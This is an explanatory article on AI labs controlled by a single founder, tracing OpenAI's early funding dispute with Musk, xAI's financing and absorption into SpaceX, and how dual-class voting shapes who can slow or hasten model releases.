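# AI labs funded or controlled by a single wealthy founder, and what that does to safety discipline

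## What it means for one founder to fund and control an AI lab

Some of the companies that build the most capable AI models answer to one person, who founded the company, supplied or attracted its money, and holds enough votes to decide its major business alone. Elon Musk has that position at SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed his AI lab, xAI, in February 2026. Mark Zuckerberg has it at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. A lab's safety discipline is its practice of testing models before release, publishing the results, and holding a model back when the results are bad. A founder whom nobody can overrule might damage that discipline by ignoring a worried safety team, or protect it by ignoring an investor who wants the product out by the end of the quarter.

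A frontier lab, one that trains models at or near the limit of what AI can do, spends billions of dollars before it earns much. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, still raises money from investors eleven years after its founding. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described its latest round in November. Such a lab needs someone to keep paying, and whoever pays can usually attach conditions. An investor who wants a return will tend to press for an early release, while a donor who fears a catastrophe may press for a late one.

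### Money and votes

The founder's own money, outside money invested because of the founder's reputation, and voting control have different effects, but accounts of founder-led labs often conflate them.

A founder who funds a lab from a private fortune, or from another company, has no investors to satisfy as long as the money lasts. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, grew with money from a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded.

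Outside investors' money, like a founder's, may arrive long before any product. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation without releasing anything, as Maginative's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines* noted in 2025. Mira Murati, previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, has raised money for Thinking Machines Lab on a comparable reputation. By September 2026 the company was in talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. It was seeking $5 billion to $6 billion, and Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, put Nvidia's share at about half. Outside investors can refuse to invest again, and one that also makes the chips labs use to train their models can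 apply pressure through chip supply as well.

Founder control is one founder's power to decide major company matters alone, through shareholder votes, board votes, or both. It does not require the founder to provide any funding. At Meta, Zuckerberg has most of the votes, but the company pays for its AI work from its own earnings. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201 billion for 2025 against costs of $118 billion. Musk, by contrast, provided a large share of OpenAI's early funding but did not control its board.

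| Lab | Founder's own money | Outside money raised on the founder's name | One founder has voting control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015–2019 | Yes; Musk, a co-founder, was the main early backer | Some, from other donors and later investors | No; a nonprofit board governed |
| xAI, in SpaceX since February 2026 | Some, along with money from Musk's other companies | Yes, on a large scale | Yes |
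| DeepSeek | Yes, through Liang's hedge fund | Not in its early years | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not the main source | Yes | Voting terms not public |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Not the main source | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No; company earnings pay | No | Yes |

### How a minority of the shares becomes a majority of the votes

Most companies give every share one vote, so a founder who sells more than half of the shares loses the majority of votes. With dual-class shares, one class of stock carries more votes per share than the other, so a founder can keep a majority of the votes while owning a minority of the stock. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds 10 with ten votes each, and other investors hold 90 with one vote each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, with a tenth of the stock.

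A founder who holds a fraction *s* of the shares, with *k* votes per share while all other shares carry one, casts *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*) of the votes. This is a majority whenever *s* is larger than 1/(*k* + 1), a threshold of one eleventh (about 9.1%) with ten votes per share and just under 1% with 100.

Selling new shares still shrinks such a majority. If the company in the example sells ten more one-vote shares, the other investors will also have 100 votes, leaving the founder with exactly half. A founder whose lab must repeatedly raise billions therefore risks losing control unless they hold a large margin or negotiate stronger rights, as some have. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reserves the election of most directors to the ten-vote shares, and Murati reportedly obtained a board vote that outweighs all the other directors' votes combined.

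The control wedge is the gap between an owner's voting rights (the share of shareholder votes the owner can cast) and cash-flow rights (the share of the company's profits and losses that falls to the owner). In the example, it is 52.6 − 10, or 42.6 percentage points. In January 2025, Meta had 2.19 billion one-vote shares and 344 million ten-vote shares outstanding, so the ten-vote shares made up 13.6% of the stock and carried 61.1% of the votes (Meta 2025). Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the ten-vote shares, so his wedge is about 47 points, a little wider than in the example.

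Economists worry about the wedge because of private benefits of control, which are gains that a controlling owner enjoys and other shareholders do not, such as status, influence or help to the owner's other companies. SpaceX's charter, for example, leaves Musk free to run businesses that compete with SpaceX (Fortune, 2026). The founder in the example bears ten cents of every dollar the company loses but keeps all of any private benefit, so a decision that costs the company $100 million is attractive to the founder if it brings a private gain worth more than $10 million. *Not All Family Firms Are Alike* (2026) reviews work on family firms that links the separation of votes from cash flow with lost company value, but it warns against treating founder-led firms and entrenched families as one group.

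A founder's private benefit from control may favor releasing an AI model, if the founder enjoys beating a rival to launch, or holding it back, if the founder values a reputation for restraint. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares, and ordinary shareholders have little more financial reason than the founder to count that harm. A narrow wedge between the founder's control and ownership is also not enough to ensure safety discipline. A founder who owns and pays for the whole lab has no wedge and bears all of the lab's financial losses, but nobody inside the company can overrule that founder.

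### Who can hurry or slow a release

In an ordinary company, at least seven groups can hurry or slow a release: investors, the board, customers, staff, lenders, regulators and courts. Founder control takes formal power from investors and the board. The other five keep their powers, although staff lose a possible ally.

Other shareholders lose the ability to win a vote that the founder opposes. In 2024 a shareholder proposal asked Meta to publish a report on the misinformation and disinformation risks of generative AI. The Illinois State Treasurer's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) estimates that a majority of the one-vote shares backed the proposal, but it failed. The figure is an estimate because Meta does not publish results by class of share, and it assumes that Zuckerberg voted every ten-vote share as management recommended. Across six proposals in 2024 and 2025, the estimates of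 support outside Zuckerberg's block range from 53% to 84%. The AI vote is good evidence that a founder's votes can block scrutiny, but weak evidence about release decisions, because the proposal asked for a report and not for a slower product.

Investors keep the power to withhold the next payment. How much this constrains a founder depends on where the lab's money comes from, so funding and control need separate treatment. In *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025), several venture capitalists explained why investors accept such terms. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures reasoned that a large company would probably pay at least the invested sum just to hire Murati's team, so investors could expect their money back in the worst case and were in effect buying an option on the next Meta or Google. Garfinkle added that founders have to keep earning these terms, because after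 mediocre results the next investors ask for ordinary governance again. This check works on a founder who needs another round, but it hardly constrains one whose company can fund the lab from profits. It also rewards commercial performance, so it is as likely to speed up a release as to delay one.

A board normally hires and dismisses the chief executive and can reject a plan. Directors whom the founder can replace or outvote may still ask awkward questions, but they cannot block the founder's decisions. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures told Garfinkle that a founder who wins every board vote removes the board's core function as a check on major decisions. Stock exchanges also let controlled companies, meaning listed companies in which one holder has most of the votes, skip some governance requirements, and SpaceX has announced that it will use such exemptions.

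The remaining pressures come from people whose power does not depend on shares:

- Customers can leave or set conditions, and some of them are very large. The US government accounts for about a fifth of SpaceX's business, by Semafor's account, and Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put the contract under which Anthropic, a competing AI lab, buys computing power from SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month.
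- Staff can refuse work, resign or speak in public. They cannot appeal over the founder's head to a board with power of its own.
- Lenders can write conditions into a loan, and no shareholder vote cancels a debt.
- Regulators can fine a company or forbid a product, whoever owns it.
- Courts can hear claims from people whom a product has injured, and from minority shareholders.

Only some of this encourages care. Long contracts for computing power push labs to move quickly, because the bills fall due whether or not a model is ready. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered into agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Regulators and courts often act only after a release has done harm.

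Outside restraint is also weak at labs without a controlling founder. Rosenbacke and colleagues found that none of the leading labs had yet described anyone outside the company who could stop anything; outsiders could only ask, warn or publish. Their paper is an argument, not a systematic survey, and three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. But if they are right, most of the practical power to stop a release in time lies inside the company, and founder control concentrates that power in one person.

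### Three hypotheses

According to the *weakening hypothesis*, founder control erodes safety discipline because nobody can overrule the founder. Any safeguard that depends on objections from directors or a safety team then works only while the founder is willing to tolerate them. Evidence for the hypothesis would be that founder-controlled labs test less, or publish less about their tests, than competitors of similar size and skill. Stronger evidence would be specific releases that the founder pushed through despite opposition from staff or directors. A lack of recorded objections would prove little, since people who expect to be overruled may not object. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a useful measure, the number of decisions that changed after somebody challenged them.

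According to the *strengthening hypothesis*, a founder's control protects safety discipline because nobody else can force a release. It predicts unilateral caution, meaning that a lab will delay, restrict or cancel a release even though its competitors do not. A lab gives up nothing by holding back a model that nobody would have bought, so better evidence would be a founder who turned down revenue or market share for the sake of safety, against the wishes of people who would otherwise have had a say. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply a similar standard when they treat an unused and untested power to stop as only a claim.

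A founder who controls an AI lab can overrule internal opposition to slowing down, but still faces pressure from competitors. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its most capable systems, and Musk publicly replied that Amodei was right. Musk had the votes to slow SpaceX's AI work without anyone else's consent, but he had no such control over OpenAI or Google. A lab that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier while the others carry on.

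The *spread hypothesis* is that founder control neither strengthens nor weakens safety discipline on average, but ties a lab's conduct to the founder's own views. A board needs a position most of its members can accept, which tends to rule out both recklessness and great sacrifice. A single founder does not have to compromise, so some founder-controlled labs would be more careful than any lab under an ordinary board, and others more careless. If the hypothesis is right, these labs should vary widely in ways that match what their founders already believed, and a lab should change abruptly when its founder changes their mind. If control made no difference, these labs would vary no more than others do.

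None of these tests can isolate the effect of founder control, because there are only a handful of labs to compare and they differ in age, size, country and source of money as well as in who holds the votes. Investors also grant unusual control mainly to founders with unusual records, so a lab may be careful because of its founder rather than its voting arrangement. Changes within one company over time are better evidence than a ranking of labs, as are decisions where the wishes of both the founder and other people are on record.

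Much of the record comes from the system cards and frontier safety frameworks that developers publish. A system card, which some developers call a model card, describes a model's testing, risks and safeguards. Its publication date also matters, because a card that appears weeks after the model cannot have informed the first users. A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, so outsiders can compare the lab's later conduct with what it promised.

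Researchers have begun to grade these policies, including the parts that affect who can object. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses criteria that include whether any body other than the board oversees decisions and whether the company's leaders set a strong tone on risk. One developer's policy scored 0% on oversight by other bodies and 25% on tone. These grades measure what a company has written down, but a lab can publish an excellent framework and ignore it, or test carefully and publish nothing. The account of what people did before a particular release therefore deserves more weight than the policy in force at the time.

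## OpenAI from 2015 to 2019: what happened when the main backer left

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, so it had no shareholders. Musk was only one of several directors, but he provided most of the lab's money in its first two years and could stop giving.

The founders intended the board to be able to block dangerous releases. In November 2015 Sam Altman, a co-founder who later became chief executive, proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that the lab would probably work better as an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. OpenAI published this exchange in December 2024, along with many emails from the later dispute, while Musk was suing it (OpenAI, 2024). The emails are good evidence of what people wrote at the time, but OpenAI chose which ones to publish.

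### The $1 billion promise

In an October 2015 email, which The Verge found among the trial exhibits, Altman suggested that Musk commit $100 million. According to emails that OpenAI (2024) released in March 2024, Musk told the other founders that $100 million would sound hopeless, that they should announce $1 billion, and that he would cover whatever other donors did not provide.

Donors gave OpenAI $133.2 million through 2021, about 13% of the $1 billion announced, according to *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023). By OpenAI's count, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk wrote in 2023 that he had donated $100 million, but in April 2026 he testified that he had given $38 million "in strict monetary terms", as Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported. He added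 that he had also contributed his ideas and reputation.

How much of the early budget Musk covered depends on the years counted. The nonprofit's tax returns, which ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects, give these totals:

| Year | Donations received | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million |

If all of Musk's $38 million had arrived by the end of 2017, it would have covered 95% of the first two years' spending. The true share was probably lower. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, noted in November 2017 that Musk had complained of providing 70% of the cash contributions. That would be about $33 million, or 82% of what the lab had spent. Musk's $38 million equals 42% of spending through the end of 2018. Briefly's *Judge clears path for Elon Musk's OpenAI lawsuit* noted that Musk's lawsuit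 put his share of early funding at about 60%.

### Why the founders decided they needed billions

In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the lab needed ten times as many graphics chips within two months. Engineers had recently learned to run one experiment across hundreds of chips at once, and Sutskever believed that nearly all progress came from running big experiments quickly. So the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger than before.

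A month later he estimated that the next step would take at most $12 million in equipment and $5 million to $6 million in running costs, which donors could manage. But hardware spending would have to grow exponentially. He thought the lab could ultimately build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, with less than $10 billion of hardware. That ceiling was ten times the sum the founders had announced and about 75 times what donors eventually gave.

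Musk accepted that the structure might have to change. Brockman reported after a meeting in July that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. In August, after OpenAI's software beat leading professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, Musk wrote that it was time for the next step. At trial he again said that he had supported a for-profit entity, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The founders quarreled over who would control the new company.

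### Musk's terms, and the objection to them

Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the equity, according to messages from Shivon Zilis, his liaison with OpenAI, and OpenAI says he also insisted on being chief executive. In September he proposed a board on which he would fill four seats and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would fill three between them. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but expected to lose it quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. At 16 he would have a quarter of the votes. He added that if everyone else was against the founders by then, the founders should probably lose.

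However, the board could not have grown without Musk's cooperation. His proposal required all but one of the existing directors to approve a new one. On a board of seven, any two directors could therefore block an appointment, and Musk would have chosen four. Whatever he intended in September 2017, he could have kept his majority for as long as he liked.

On September 20 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that the structure gave Musk a path to absolute control over AGI, even though he said he did not want it. The founders had started OpenAI partly because they feared that Demis Hassabis, head of Google's DeepMind, might create an AGI dictatorship, and the two thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could create one. Musk had argued that their ability to quit was their greatest power. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more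 than any individual in it, so a threat to leave would lose its force just when they needed it. They also worried about succession. OpenAI (2026) recalls in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI.

Brockman and Sutskever also admitted that they had kept these concerns to themselves because they feared losing Musk and Altman as partners, and that the prospect of a financial return had made them less willing to argue about control. Musk had silenced two of the lab's most senior people without holding a majority. The weakening hypothesis predicts this effect, but here it came from his money and standing rather than from votes. When the two did object, Musk had no votes to overrule them with, and the plan failed.

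Musk answered the same day that he would no longer fund OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay, saying that otherwise he was a fool paying for their startup. He told the jury in 2026 that they had gone back on an agreement and wanted as much equity as they could get. Michigan Public (2026) reported that he had felt entitled to initial control and the largest shareholding because he had provided much of the early funding.

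### What happened when the money stopped

OpenAI says that Musk withheld funding during the talks and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations. According to the tax return in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, the lab held $6.8 million in cash and savings at the end of 2017, less than three months' spending at that year's rate. It also owed $3 million to its own officers, directors or key employees.

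In October Zilis relayed Musk's conditions. OpenAI says he wanted two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit staff away. It concedes that Musk might have resumed funding if they had accepted. Brockman and Sutskever never agreed to the conditions, because they doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money and feared that Musk would start a competitor anyway.

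Musk's lawyers drew a less flattering account from Brockman's private journal. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever wanted a for-profit company and wanted Musk out, and that converting the nonprofit without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He also wrote that they could not claim to be committed to the nonprofit, because that would be a lie if they converted it three months later. OpenAI answers that the entry explains why they refused Musk's conditions, and that nobody told him they had accepted. The journal does support Musk's complaint that the others were still considering a for-profit without him.

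Musk then pressed for a merger with Tesla, his electric car company. OpenAI says the plan came with an immediate budget of $1 billion. Brockman and Sutskever had already warned that Tesla's duty to maximize its shareholders' returns did not fit the lab's mission, and the staff did not want to work there. The lab had already been useful to Tesla. By OpenAI's account, Musk asked for a team in early 2017 to help fix Tesla's self-driving software, and he later hired one of its members, Andrej Karpathy. Such gains would have been a private benefit of control if Musk had owned the lab, but he was a donor.

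On January 31, 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" unless it took immediate and dramatic action. Brockman replied that the lab should put more effort into safety and not risk destroying the world in a close race. Musk left the board three weeks later, saying he would pursue AGI at Tesla. An OpenAI employee testified in 2026 that Musk had called them a "jackass" when they challenged him over AI safety. That testimony came from his opponents' side, but his own emails also show that he mostly pushed for speed and scale, even though he had helped found the lab out of concern for safety.

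### Investors take the donors' place

In March 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit company, controlled by its nonprofit, in which investors could earn returns only up to a set limit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, as *A Billion-Dollar Myth* recounts. That was more than seven times the total donors ever gave. By 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Donations fell from $33.6 million in 2019 to $2.7 million in 2020 and about $3,000 in 2021.

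A lab with one main backer has a strong reason to find another source of money, because the backer can demand control and leave if refused. Those who can afford to replace a billionaire are mostly investors, and the lab must then sell something to keep them interested. OpenAI's nonprofit board kept its formal power and used it to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023, but the lab had come to depend on a company with products to sell. In December 2018, Altman was also arranging to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, so one company could pressure the lab as both an investor and a supplier.

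Musk agreed at trial that for-profit status "creates some safety risk", and that xAI, the competitor he founded in 2023, has the same problem. This is an argument about incentives, and the emails about his departure contain no example of a model the lab released too early because an investor wanted it. The emails also do not cover Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI.

Rising computing costs might have pushed OpenAI toward investors even if Musk had stayed. The order of events favors this explanation, because Sutskever made his estimate and Musk accepted the case for a for-profit company before Musk stopped paying. Both of Musk's plans, a new company and a merger with Tesla, would also have brought in shareholders. In December 2018 he told the founders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that they needed billions per year or should give up.

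OpenAI could still pay its bills after Musk left. Its spending rose 80% in 2018, and donations covered almost all of it, including $20 million that a donor had promised in 2017, before Musk left. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. He was presumably counting on money still to come, because the nonprofit ended the year with enough cash for less than five months of spending. Still, OpenAI does not seem to have taken investors in 2019 just to cover its immediate expenses.

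OpenAI could have waited longer to take investors if donors had paid the full $1 billion. If that sum had been available from the start of 2018, and spending had tripled every year from that year's $51.5 million, the money would have lasted until early 2021. OpenAI could have done two more years of research as a nonprofit without owing anyone a return, but it would then have faced the same choice. Computing costs are therefore a better explanation than Musk's departure for why OpenAI took investors at all. His departure affected when it took them, and it meant that the money came from Microsoft rather than from a company that Musk controlled.

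### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case, and sued again in federal court in August. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust (a legal duty to use the money for a particular charitable purpose), and that Altman and Brockman had broken it and enriched themselves. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself, had left when he could not control it, and was now trying to slow a competitor.

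Before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found some support for both accounts. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, calling the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up" and citing evidence that Musk had considered making the lab for-profit, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she let the case go to a jury because there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure, as Reuters' *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (2026) reported. Musk conceded on the stand that no contract set the terms of his donations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He said he had relied on the lab's mission and corporate charter.

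On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

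The jury never got past the first question on its form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so it did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust or unjustly enriched themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jury also left open whether Microsoft had helped them and whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival project should count against him. Gonzalez Rogers had kept the question of whether AI threatens humanity's survival out of the trial.

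Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, PBS reported. The judge suggested that Musk would have a hard time on appeal, according to Fortune (2026), and said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Because the jury ruled only on timing, a successful appeal would probably reopen the dispute over the nonprofit's mission without settling it.

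## xAI: who paid for it and who controls it

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023. That month he also signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. When he introduced xAI in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would build it himself and try to do it well. His theory of safety was that an AI designed to be as curious and truth-seeking as possible would find humanity too interesting to destroy.

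Three years later, in August 2026, Musk gave a bleaker reason. He told the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) took the remark from The Information and ridiculed it, so some context may be missing. But the remark fits what he said in 2023, when he also called the technology dangerous, expected others to build it anyway, and concluded that he should compete. A founder who reasons like this may support a slowdown by the whole industry, as Musk did in September, but has little reason to use his control to slow down alone.

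xAI began as a benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to consider a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Nevada records show that it had dropped this status by May 9, 2024, less than three weeks before it announced its first large funding round. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public mission.

### Who supplied the cash

xAI raised most of its money in five steps:

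| Date | Amount | Main investors |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $135 million, out of $1 billion sought | Not named |
| May 2024 | $6 billion | Valor Equity Partners, Vy Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Fidelity, Kingdom Holding |
| December 2024 | $6 billion | Many of the same, with BlackRock, Morgan Stanley, Nvidia, AMD, and state-backed funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi |
| Mid-2025 | $5 billion in shares and $5 billion in debt | SpaceX, reportedly for $2 billion of the shares; various lenders |
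| January 2026 | $20 billion | Valor, Fidelity, StepStone, Baron Capital, Nvidia, Cisco, and the Qatari and Abu Dhabi funds |

Tesla also agreed in January 2026 to invest about $2 billion. That and SpaceX's reported $2 billion make up about a tenth of the total, and other shareholders own most of Tesla and about half of SpaceX. xAI's announcements gave no figure for Musk's personal contribution. He attracted the money, and some of it came from companies he runs, but most of it belonged to other people, so it is misleading to say that he funds the lab.

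The accounts in SpaceX's registration statement support this. They combine SpaceX, xAI and X (formerly Twitter) for past years as well as the present. Together, the three companies took in a net $11.8 billion from investors and lenders in 2024, about as much as xAI raised in its two rounds that year, and a net $26.4 billion in 2025.

Two mergers then moved the lab into larger companies. In March 2025 xAI bought X in exchange for shares, valuing xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting its $12 billion of debt. The people who had helped Musk buy Twitter became investors in xAI, which gained X's posts and advertising income. SpaceX acquired the combined company, valued at $250 billion, on February 2, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SpaceX accounted for both mergers as transactions between companies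 under common control, meaning the same person controlled the buyer and the seller. Musk had therefore kept control of xAI while outsiders supplied most of its cash.

SpaceX raised the next large sum from the public. Its offering brought in a record $75 billion and valued the company at $1.77 trillion, and its shares began trading on June 12, 2026 (The Daily Record, *Musk's SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX had already pledged more than three-quarters of the expected proceeds to repay debt held by Valor, X and xAI's investors and to buy radio spectrum, which left less than $18 billion for expanding its AI business. Much of the public's money thus went to people who had financed Musk's companies earlier. Antonio Gracias, who runs Valor, is also a SpaceX director.

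### How many votes Musk has

SpaceX's Class A shares, which it sold to the public, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. As of May 1, 2026, Musk held 849 million of the 6.93 billion Class A shares and 5.22 billion of the 5.60 billion Class B shares. That gave him 53.04 billion of 62.96 billion votes, or 84.2%. The public offering added 556 million Class A shares, none of them his, which reduced his share of the votes to 83.5%.

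Other published figures are based on different share counts. The 85.1% that Axios and others reported includes 350 million Class B shares that Musk could buy at short notice under his stock options. The 82.4% on the cover of the registration statement leaves out those shares and uses share counts from March 31, before other holders converted 86 million Class B shares into Class A.

Estimates of Musk's share of the equity vary more, because 1.3 billion of his Class B shares are unvested: he can vote them now but will keep them only if SpaceX meets certain targets. The percentages below follow from the counts in the filing:

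| How the shares are counted | Votes before offering | Votes after | Equity before | Equity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outstanding shares, May 1 | 84.2% | 83.5% | 48.4% | 46.4% |
| With Musk's 350 million option shares | 85.1% | 84.4% | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Without his unvested shares | 80.1% | 79.3% | 42.4% | 40.4% |
| All outstanding shares, March 31 | 83.2% | 82.4% | 48.5% | 46.4% |

*'It's crazy': SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company* (Tully, 2026) put Musk's share at 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. Those figures came from reports that predate the public filing, and they probably left out his unvested shares. It is reasonable to leave those shares out of his equity, because he may never earn them, but they should count toward his votes because he can already vote them. The best estimate is therefore that he will hold 83.5% of the votes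 and about 40% of the equity after the offering, a control wedge of 43 percentage points. Zuckerberg's wedge at Meta is slightly wider.

Musk is unlikely to lose his voting majority even if SpaceX sells hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of new shares to outsiders. SpaceX's charter authorizes 36.1 billion Class A shares, and if the company issued all of them to other people, he would still have 57.6% of the votes. At the offering price, SpaceX needed about 444 million new shares to buy Cursor, which would have reduced his share of the votes by only 0.6 percentage points.

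### Who can remove Musk

Class B shareholders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of eight. All shareholders, voting together, elect the rest. Musk has a large majority in both votes, so he can choose the entire board.

Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, and he holds 93% of them, so the other shareholders and directors could not dismiss him even if they all wanted to. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities, and the shares keep their ten votes each if he transfers them to family members. SpaceX's charter therefore lets him pass control to his children. Brockman and Sutskever worried about the same possibility when they objected to his plan for OpenAI.

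Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, and independent committees to set executives' pay and nominate directors, but it exempts controlled companies from these rules. A controlled company must still have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors, and SpaceX's will review most transactions of more than $120,000 between the company and its insiders. That review is a real check on deals with Musk's other businesses, but it does not give anyone a say over when to release a model.

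SpaceX shareholders have fewer ways to raise a concern than Meta shareholders, whose proposal for a report on AI misinformation at least reached a vote. Under SpaceX's bylaws, anyone who proposes a resolution on such a subject must have held at least $1 million of stock, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months. They must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk hold only 16.5% of the votes in total, so a proposal cannot qualify unless its sponsor also solicits Musk.

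### Does SpaceX's other income free the lab from commercial pressure?

SpaceX has a profitable business that could support its AI lab, now called SpaceXAI. SpaceX sells Starlink satellite internet access to millions of subscribers, and Starlink provides most of the income in its Connectivity segment. If that income could pay for AI research, Musk could postpone a model for as long as he liked without asking investors for money.

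The AI segment spends far more than Starlink earns. It had revenue of about $3.2 billion in 2025, according to the venture investor Tunguz, but this includes X. Without X's older advertising business, the segment brought in 6.7% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $1.25 billion, by the count in Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. Its losses and spending compare with Connectivity's operating income as follows:

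| Period | AI operating result | AI capital spending | Connectivity operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion | $4.4 billion |
| January–March 2026 | −$2.5 billion | $7.7 billion | $1.2 billion |
| April–June 2026 | −$1.3 billion | $15.8 billion | $1.7 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Probably a small profit | $16.4 billion | $2.4 billion |

The second-quarter figures come from SiliconANGLE (2026), Fortune (2026) and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). SpaceX's total operating profit in the third quarter was $2.79 billion, so the AI and rocket segments together earned about $0.4 billion. The AI segment probably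 made a profit, because the rocket segment has been losing money.

Investors and lenders covered the AI segment's shortfall in 2025. Subtracting equipment spending from earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs gives a rough shortfall of $14.0 billion, which matches Morningstar's estimate of the segment's negative cash flow. By the same calculation, the satellite and rocket segments had nothing left for AI, because they earned $7.8 billion and spent $8.0 billion on equipment. The Next Web and Tunguz therefore overstate Starlink's contribution when they describe it as paying for the rest of the company.

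By the spring of 2026 SpaceX needed more of their money. In the first three months of the year its operations brought in $1.0 billion, it spent $10.1 billion on equipment, and its cash fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion. At that rate the remaining cash would have lasted less than six months.

Since then, renting out computers has become a large source of revenue for the AI segment. Under contracts signed with SpaceX in May 2026, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to use about 325,000 Nvidia chips until May 2029. The full price comes to $15 billion a year, almost five times the segment's 2025 revenue. One customer, apparently Anthropic, provided 19.5% of SpaceX's entire revenue in the second quarter, even though it paid a reduced fee for part of that time. In the third quarter, when Google was also renting capacity, the AI segment's revenue nearly tripled to $7.56 billion and overtook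 Connectivity's $5.25 billion.

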